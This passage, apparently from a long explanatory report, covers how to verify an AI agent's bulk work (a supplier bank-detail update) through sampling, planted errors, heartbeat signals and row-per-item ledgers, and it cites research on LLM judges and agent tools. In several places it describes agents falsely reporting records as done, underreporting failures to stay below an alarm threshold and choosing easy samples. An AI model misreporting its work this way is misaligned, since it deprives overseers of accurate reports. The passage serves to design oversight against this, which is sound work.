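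Code can't do this when the missing thing has no identifier, such as a condition the agent left out of a contract summary. Fox, Markham and colleagues studied the problem in notes of medical consultations in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). They gave model judges pairs of notes that were identical except for one error, and recorded how often the judge gave the flawed note the lower score. The eight judge designs had rates of 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was something added or altered, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission, where a coin flip would give 0.5.

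Rewording the question didn't help much. Listing the facts in the consultation first, then checking the note for each one, worked better. This replaces the open question "is anything missing?" with a series of specific ones. Even so, the two versions of this method caught only 25% and 37% of the notes with omissions, and wrongly flagged 2.7% and 6.2% of the complete notes.

Using a more capable model to look for missing items may only produce more suggested additions. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) had models review sets of acceptable answers. When two answers were missing, models with 7 to 14 billion parameters recovered them only 10–15% of the time, even though they suggested about one unnecessary addition to each complete set. A frontier model found more, but mainly because it was more willing to suggest additions.

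### A signal that the check ran

The next remedy is to have the checking program report even when it finds no exceptions. One line, such as "Checked 50 of 50 records at 14:05, 0 exceptions", lets the clerk tell a clean run from a crash.

Something also has to detect a missing line. In Wu's system, a monitoring script was down for seven days because nothing was monitoring it. The script now updates a small file whenever it runs, and a separate job checks how old the file is. The warning should also go by a route that doesn't depend on whatever might be broken. When the system's message gateway went down for nine hours, three independent alarms failed, including one that a night-time filter had silenced.

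This signal proves that the program ran, but not that it checked anything. The 67 checks with no code would have reported success on time every day. Wu discovered them when one check didn't go off during what the study calls sabotage validation, which means breaking something on purpose to see whether the check for it goes off.

The clerk could do a version of this in every run by keeping an invented supplier, whose account number doesn't match its form, in the data that the checking program reads. A working check will always list that supplier, so an empty list means that something broke. Each rule needs its own planted error, and the invented supplier must be somewhere that the payment run can't reach. Planted errors can't reveal a kind of mistake that nobody has thought of, though.

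### Sampling the records reported as done

To find mistakes like that, the clerk has to look at records that seem fine. This takes more of a person's time than any other remedy, but the clerk doesn't have to look at all of them.

Suppose the agent reports 47 records as done and five of them are wrong. The clerk picks ten of the 47 at random and compares each with its form. The chance that all five wrong records are among the 37 the clerk doesn't pick is:

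(37 × 36 × 35 × 34 × 33) / (47 × 46 × 45 × 44 × 43) = 28%

So the sample catches at least one wrong record 72% of the time. At two minutes a record, checking the sample takes 20 minutes. The table shows the chance of catching at least one wrong record in other cases.

| Wrong records among the 47 | Sample of 10 | Sample of 20 | Sample of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 43% | 64% |
| 2 | 38% | 68% | 87% |
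| 5 | 72% | 95% | 99.6% |

If Harlow Paper's record is the only wrong one out of 50, a random sample of ten will probably miss it. Sampling is much better at finding failures that affect many records. If the agent stops after 11 records and reports all 50 as done, checking two at random will expose the failure 96% of the time.

A clean sample from a large batch also puts a limit on the error rate. If a proportion p of the records is wrong, the chance of drawing 60 correct ones in a row is (1 − p)^60, which falls to 5% when p is 4.9%. After 60 clean draws, the clerk can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 5%. In a batch of 5,000 records, more than 240 could still be wrong. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 clean draws.

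The calculation assumes that the clerk recognises every wrong record in the sample. If the clerk overlooks a fifth of them, finding no errors in 60 draws shows only that the error rate is below about 6%. The draws also have to be random. An agent that picks its own sample could pick the records it was most careful with, and a clerk who checks only the first ten records would miss that the agent stopped at the eleventh.

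Plain random samples can miss the records that matter most. Suppose the batch has 500 suppliers and the clerk has time to check 50. Ten of the suppliers account for most of what the company owes, and another 15 use a new form that the agent always misreads. A random sample of 50 has a 35% chance of missing all ten large suppliers and a 20% chance of missing all 15 that use the new form.

The clerk can avoid this by stratifying, which means dividing the batch into groups and sampling from each. For example, the clerk could check all ten large suppliers, five of the 15 with the new form, and 35 of the other 475. This would certainly find the problem with the new form, because any one of those 15 records would reveal it. Grouping by country would help catch a problem with Portuguese records, and grouping by position in the batch would help catch an early stop.

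To estimate the overall error rate from a stratified sample, the clerk has to weight each group's error rate by the group's size. Suppose the five sampled records with the new form are wrong and the other 45 are right. That is 10% of the sample, but it suggests that about 15 of the 500 records are wrong, or 3%.

An operator should read some of the output without a fixed checklist. Wu's operator spends 30 minutes a week reading the system's output as its user, with no coding allowed, and this continued to find more problems than the automated checks did. Wu also has a language model criticise the previous day's output. This found real problems, including two bugs in the critique system itself, but a sampling fault led the model to report a truncation that hadn't happened.

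### When the reporter knows the threshold

Random samples are also useful because nobody can plan around them. If head office investigates any overspend above 10%, a manager who is 12% over can hold back an invoice until next month and report 9%. The cost rule doesn't account for this, because it is based on the assumption that variances occur in a process regardless of whether anyone is watching.

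Baiman and Demski (1980) examined variance investigation with a principal-agent model. In this model, a principal (such as a company's owner) pays an agent (here a human employee) but can't fully observe the agent's behaviour. They showed that investigating selected variances can motivate the employee. An investigation that finds nothing, which is wasted money under the cost rule, may therefore still have been useful, because the prospect of it may have made the employee more careful.

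They also showed that breaking a cost into price and quantity variances is useful if the employee's behaviour affects the two differently. For example, a production manager who wastes material affects the quantity variance much more than the price variance. But they found that the best policy for choosing which variances to investigate is "far more subtle" than in models with only one decision-maker.

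One difficulty is deciding whether to investigate only bad results or good ones as well. If employees can only vary how hard they work, investigating bad results gives them a reason to work harder. But if they can also falsify the figures, the false figures will tend to look good, and someone who investigates only bad results will usually miss them. *Disappointment Aversion, Corporate Standards, and Variance Analysis* derives a familiar rule, under which the principal investigates when performance falls significantly out of range. The derivation depends on employees feeling disappointed when they fall short of a standard, and it isn't clear that anything similar applies to an AI agent.

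Even without a bonus to protect, an AI agent may underreport failures to stay within a threshold if its instructions mention the threshold or its training rewarded reports that passed a check. Under the batch limit in the earlier example, "47 of 50 done" is the worst result an agent can report without setting off the alarm. If each record independently has a 2% chance of failing, the agent should have exactly three failures in about 6% of weeks. If it reports three failures in half of the weeks, someone should compare its count with the records.

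If a threshold alone decides which records the clerk checks, the clerk will never catch a false "done" below it. If the clerk also checks each completed record with a probability of 10%, there is a 65% chance of checking at least one of ten false claims. Random checks can also deter a human employee from lying. When a lie has a 10% chance of discovery, the liar loses on average once the penalty is more than ten times the gain.

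Deterrence works differently for an AI agent, which may not remember the last batch. Random checks can change its behaviour only if someone uses the results, for instance to train or replace the model or rewrite its instructions. The clerk should still choose the sample after the final report arrives, so that the agent can't treat the sampled records differently.

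## What should the report on a batch contain?

Each check described so far produces a fact about a record, such as whether the system saved the change or whether the saved number matches the form. These facts belong in the ledger, and a program should calculate the clerk's summary from it. If the agent writes the summary separately, it can differ from the ledger, and the clerk will probably read only the summary.

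### One row for every item

The program that starts the run should create the ledger before the agent does anything. For the 50 suppliers, it makes one row per form in the clerk's inbox and sets every status to "not attempted". If the agent never gets to a supplier, that supplier's row keeps that status.

Each row needs an identifier, a status, the evidence for the status, and the state in which the agent left the record. The status should come from a short closed list, because no program can count free-text entries like "mostly done". Six statuses are enough for the supplier job:

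| Status | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Done and checked | The system saved the change, and the record matches a separate reading of the form |
| Done unchecked | The system saved the change, but nobody and nothing has compared the record with the form |
| Failed | The agent tried, but the system rejected the change or a check found the result wrong |
| Skipped | The agent looked at the form and left the record alone, with a reason |
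| Not attempted | The log shows no work on the record |
| Uncertain | The evidence can't settle whether the change took effect |

"Uncertain" is for cases like a lost reply from the payment system, where both "failed" and "done" would be guesses. *AgentFaultBench* (2026), a test of how agents recover when their tools fail, similarly counts an identifier as impossible to assess, rather than wrong, when an agent's output is too broken to contain one.

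The evidence should be something the agent didn't write, such as an entry in the payment system's log or the account number that a program read back from the saved record. The last column matters because the clerk has to treat an untouched record differently from a half-written one.

The program should assign the statuses and raise a record to "done and checked" only on evidence. The agent should only be able to lower a status. The program can accept an agent's report that a record failed without proof, since Advani found that agents' reports of failure were much more reliable than their reports of success.

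### Counting the rows

A program then counts the rows with each status, so the total doesn't depend on the agent's account. The six counts must add up to the number of forms in the inbox. If they don't, the program should print the difference and leave out the percentage.

Each result also has to end up in the right row. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) gave 24 models 15 kinds of logic task, and some answers came back malformed or not at all. When they sent problems in batches, they matched answers to problems by identifier, not by order. If the 12th of 50 suppliers' results were missing and a program matched the other 49 by order, rows 12 to 49 would each show the next supplier's result.

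Arkoudas and Batzoglou generally kept malformed answers and labelled them, so anyone who opens the released files can see them. They also reran failures, typically at least three times. But if a problem got no response at all, for example because of a server error, they removed it from the denominator.

That is a reasonable way to measure how well a model reasons, since a server error has nothing to do with logic, but it could still inflate some models' scores. Arkoudas and Batzoglou mention that some advanced GPT models often declined to answer the hardest problems. If any of those problems were recorded as "no response", the remaining ones were easier than the full set. The clerk shouldn't use this rule, because it would turn "47 of 50" into "47 of 47" if server errors stopped three updates.

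*Rózsa* (2026) describes a program that settles algebra problems and produces a checkable certificate for each answer. The paper includes unsolved problems in the denominator when it reports the program's score. On one set, the program solved 147 of 821 problems, or 17.9%. The judge accepted every certificate the program submitted, so leaving out the 674 unsolved problems would have raised the score to 100%.

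On another set, the program solved 199 of 200 problems in a rerun and missed the same problem as in the official results. This is better evidence that the two runs agree than the matching count alone, because two runs with the same count could miss different problems.

### The full page for 50 suppliers

A program could produce this report for the run that the agent summed up as "47 of 50 done". The names and amounts are invented.

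**Bank detail changes for 50 suppliers, run ended at 14:05**

47 records match their forms. Three don't, and we owe those three suppliers $406,000. Hold their payments before the 17:00 payment run.

| Status | Suppliers | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|
| Done and checked | 47 | $94,000 |
| Done unchecked | 0 | $0 |
| Failed | 3 | $406,000 |
| Skipped | 0 | $0 |
| Not attempted | 0 | $0 |
| Uncertain | 0 | $0 |
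| Total | 50 | $500,000 |
| Expected, from the inbox and the accounts | 50 | $500,000 |

| Cause | Supplier | Owed | State of the record | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account number too long for the payment system | 1013 Costa Cork | $210,000 | Unchanged, old account | IT lengthens the field to 25 characters, then the agent retries |
| Account number too long for the payment system | 1031 Lima Tiles | $150,000 | Unchanged, old account | Same fix as Costa Cork |
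| Digit missing from the form | 1044 Brook Metals | $46,000 | New bank name, old account number | Clerk restores the old bank name and rings the supplier on the number already on file |

Corrected during the run: 1022 Harlow Paper. The first attempt saved Harlow Print's account number. The second attempt matched the form.

Checks:

- Changes to suppliers outside the list: none in the payment system's log.
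- Second reading of each form by another developer's model: ran on all 50, and 47 saved records match.
- Planted error: found.
- Check by a person: not done yet. After the agent finished, the program drew ten of the 47 at random and marked them in the ledger.

Full ledger: supplier_changes.csv (50 rows, one per form).

### What the clerk gains

The page gives the same count as "47 of 50 done", but the clerk can act on it without opening anything else. The three exceptions account for more than four-fifths of the money. One change to the payment system will probably fix two of them, and another run could easily make the third worse.

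The line about Harlow Paper is for whoever maintains the agent, because an agent that confused two similar names once may do it again. The clerk doesn't need to act on it. The clerk can also see that nobody has checked a sample yet, which would not appear on a page that listed only successful checks.

The agent can still help with the page, for example by suggesting a likely cause for each failure. But the program should fill in the numbers, and the clerk should treat the causes as guesses until a fix works.

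### 5,000 suppliers and 300 exceptions

A list of names works for three exceptions but not for 300. At two minutes each, the clerk would need ten hours to go through them. With 5,000 suppliers, the totals can stay as they are, but the second table should have one row per cause:

| Cause | Suppliers | Owed | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection lost halfway through a change | 31 | $290,000 | Program restores the old details, then the agent retries |
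| Form names a different company from the record | 9 | $1,250,000 | Clerk rings each supplier |
| Account number too long for the payment system | 180 | $1,900,000 | IT lengthens the field, then the agent retries |
| Digits missing from the form | 74 | $610,000 | Clerk sends a standard email asking for a new form |
| Unknown | 6 | $50,000 | Clerk looks at each record |
| Total | 300 | $4,100,000 | |

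The half-written records come first because the next payment run could use them. The group of nine comes second because the company owes each supplier in it about $139,000 on average, compared with about $10,600 in the group of 180. Sorting by the number of suppliers would have put the group of nine near the bottom.

A program can group failures by error message, but records with the same message don't always have the same cause. The payment system may reject a number because the supplier left out a digit or because the agent did. Showing how many similar records succeeded helps identify the cause. If 180 suppliers with long account numbers failed and none succeeded, the length is very likely the cause, but if 720 others with equally long numbers went through, it probably isn't. The retry is another test. If 178 of the 180 records succeed after IT lengthens the field, the other two should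 move to "unknown".

The clerk could read the groups of nine and six in full and open five records from each of the other groups to see if the label fits. That is 30 records, or an hour's work. The report should still name any supplier owed more than a fixed sum, whichever group it is in.

The failure rate is now 6%, three times the usual 2%, so the page should also go to whoever maintains the agent.

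### How bulk interfaces report failures

Companies loaded records into software in bulk long before they had AI agents, and much of that software already reports a result for each record. Degreed, which makes workplace training software, says users of its bulk interface can retrieve a "Success" or "Failed" status for every operation once a job is complete. Each status comes with an identifier, and each failure also includes the error details.

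Salesforce, whose software stores companies' customer records, also gives each bulk job an overall state. Salesforce defines the state "JobComplete" only as "The job was processed", so a job can be complete even though some of its records failed. The user has to request the failed records separately. Oracle's *Get Successful, Failed, and Unprocessed Records with the Bulk Operations*, a guide to connecting Oracle's software to Salesforce, lists three requests, one for each kind of record.

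The state "Failed" can mislead in the opposite direction. According to an older version of Salesforce's documentation, the software splits a job into smaller batches and retries a failed batch up to ten times. If it still can't process the batch, it marks the whole job as failed and stops. Records from earlier batches may already be in the system, so the documentation tells users to create a new job only for the records that weren't processed. Rerunning the whole job would repeat the changes that had worked.

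An agent using an interface like this could easily see "JobComplete" and report that all the records are done. The program that builds the ledger should therefore request all three lists and match them to its rows.

### All-or-nothing processing

Some systems avoid partial results by treating a batch as a single change, which programmers call a transaction. If any item fails, the system undoes the others or never saves them. For one type of record, Salesforce saves nothing if the job fails. *Auditing Future-Memory Use in Point-in-Time Language Agents* (2026) uses a similar rule for tool calls. If a batch of calls would take an agent past its limit of 64, the software rejects the whole batch.

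The clerk then doesn't need a list of which items changed, but the report still has to name the item that caused the failure, or the next attempt will fail in the same way. All-or-nothing processing also doesn't detect wrong content. If nobody had compared the records with the forms, the system would have saved Harlow Paper's wrong number along with the other 49.

This approach suits items that are useless or harmful on their own. If a company moves money between its accounts, it should record both the withdrawal and the deposit, or neither. The approach works badly for independent items, because one bad form would hold up 49 good ones. If each form has a 98% chance of success, a batch of 50 would go through only 36% of the time, and a batch of 500 almost never. It also can't be used for actions that no system can undo, such as sending an email.

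For the suppliers, the best choice is to update each record completely or not at all, and to let some records in the batch succeed even if others fail. If the payment system saved the bank's name and the account number in one transaction, Brook Metals would still have its old details. The clerk would have to get the missing digit but wouldn't have to repair the record.

### Agent tools that process items separately

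Some agent software now keeps a ledger of its own. Ehrlich and Blackman (2026), in *LCM*, describe a coding agent called Volt with a tool named llm_map. The agent gives the tool a file of items, an instruction, and a schema, which is a description of the format that each answer must have. The rest happens outside the agent's control:

1. The tool sends each item to a model in a separate call, with 16 calls running at once by default.
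2. A database records whether each item is pending, running, completed or failed, and locks an item while one worker has it so that no other worker takes it.
3. The tool checks each answer against the schema. If the format is wrong, it tells the model what the error was and asks again.
4. After a set number of retries, it marks the item as a permanent failure.

A second tool, agentic_map, works the same way but gives every item a full agent that can open files and run code. Ehrlich and Blackman decided not to build a companion tool that uses a model to combine the results, because in their experience ordinary code does this better. The same reasoning supports having code count the rows of the ledger.

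"Completed" in this database means the answer had the right format. It corresponds to "done unchecked" in the supplier ledger, because a well-formed account number can still belong to another company.

In Ehrlich and Blackman's own test of sorting and counting items in long texts, Volt scored 74.8 on average and Claude Code scored 70.3, with the same main model in both. Claude Code was slightly ahead on the two shortest lengths, while Volt led by 12.6 points at 512,000 tokens. These scores leave out tasks where the model had recognised the data from its training. Including those tasks reduces the average gap from 4.5 points to 2.3. Volt also manages long conversations differently from Claude Code, so we can't credit the whole gap to llm_map.

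### Better work and better reports

Two systems for web research offer more direct evidence about the effect of an explicit table. *Table-as-Search* (Lan, Henry and colleagues, 2026) keeps a table in a database outside the agents' conversations. An empty cell marks work still to be done, and a planning agent sends other agents to find new rows or fill empty cells.

On WideSearch, the benchmark in which agents have to compile large tables, a team of Claude Sonnet 4 agents left out less and made fewer mistakes with the shared table than without it. Recall for single cells rose from 51.9% to 58.8%, and precision rose from 63.6% to 68.0%. But the share of tables that were entirely correct rose only from 3.2% to 3.5%.

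In *A-MapReduce* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a managing agent creates a "task matrix" listing everything it needs to look up and writes a question template with blanks for the details. A program fills in the template for each row and divides the questions among search agents. When Chen and colleagues removed the matrix and the template but kept the rest of the system, the score for complete rows fell from 43.7 to 37.9 and the cost per task rose from $0.60 to $1.08.

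Giving every item its own agent wasn't always best. One task was to list the ten richest people in the world in each of six years, 60 rows in all. With 60 agents, the system took 39 minutes and cost $1.56. With six agents, one for each year, it took 32 minutes, cost $1.20 and got slightly more cells right, since a single source could fill all ten rows for a year. Supplier forms don't share a source like this, so the case for grouping them is weaker.

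These results show better work but not better reporting. A-MapReduce may make failures harder to see. If a group of lookups still fails after its retries, the tool can return rows with blank cells to preserve the table's format. The managing agent's instructions include "DO NOT output status summaries" and tell it to leave missing fields empty. A reader can't tell whether a blank means the information doesn't exist or a website was down. The system logs each attempt, so it could easily have put the reason in the table.

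Lan and colleagues' table is closer to a ledger, because it distinguishes cells that are still pending from cells that don't need filling. But both teams measured how much of each table was right, not whether the agents told the user what was missing. The case for building a report from a ledger therefore rests mostly on the fact that a program that counts rows can't leave one out because it would be awkward to mention.

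### What the ledger costs

Processing items separately usually takes more computing. OpenAI warns that a run with subagents uses more tokens than a comparable run with one agent, because each subagent does its own thinking and uses its own tools. In Chen and colleagues' test, the structure saved money, but only compared with a poorly organised team of agents. A single agent doing 50 simple updates in a row might well be cheaper than either system.

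The second reading of each form also costs money. If it cost five cents a form, the company would pay $2.50 for 50 suppliers and $250 for 5,000. Having the clerk compare every form at $2 a check would cost $100 for 50 suppliers and $10,000 for 5,000.

Someone also has to design the ledger, and a structure that suits one job can get in the way of another. On 23 tasks that needed no web search, one model that Lan and colleagues tested scored 18.2 points lower with the table, while another scored 5 points higher. With so few tasks, either change could be due to chance. Lan and colleagues suggest that future systems switch the table off when it doesn't help. For a batch, the equivalent would be to keep the ledger but have the agent fill in as little as possible, since a program can fill in most of the columns.

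The most serious weakness is that a status can still be false. In many jobs, the only evidence comes from the agent. If it has to judge whether 50 contracts contain an unusual clause, there is no outside record, such as a payment system's, to check its answers against. Requiring the agent to copy out the clause helps when it finds one, because a program can check that the text appears in the contract. When the agent reports no such clause, it has nothing to copy, so the report should mark that row "done unchecked" until a person or a second model has read the contract, even if that leaves most of the batch unchecked.
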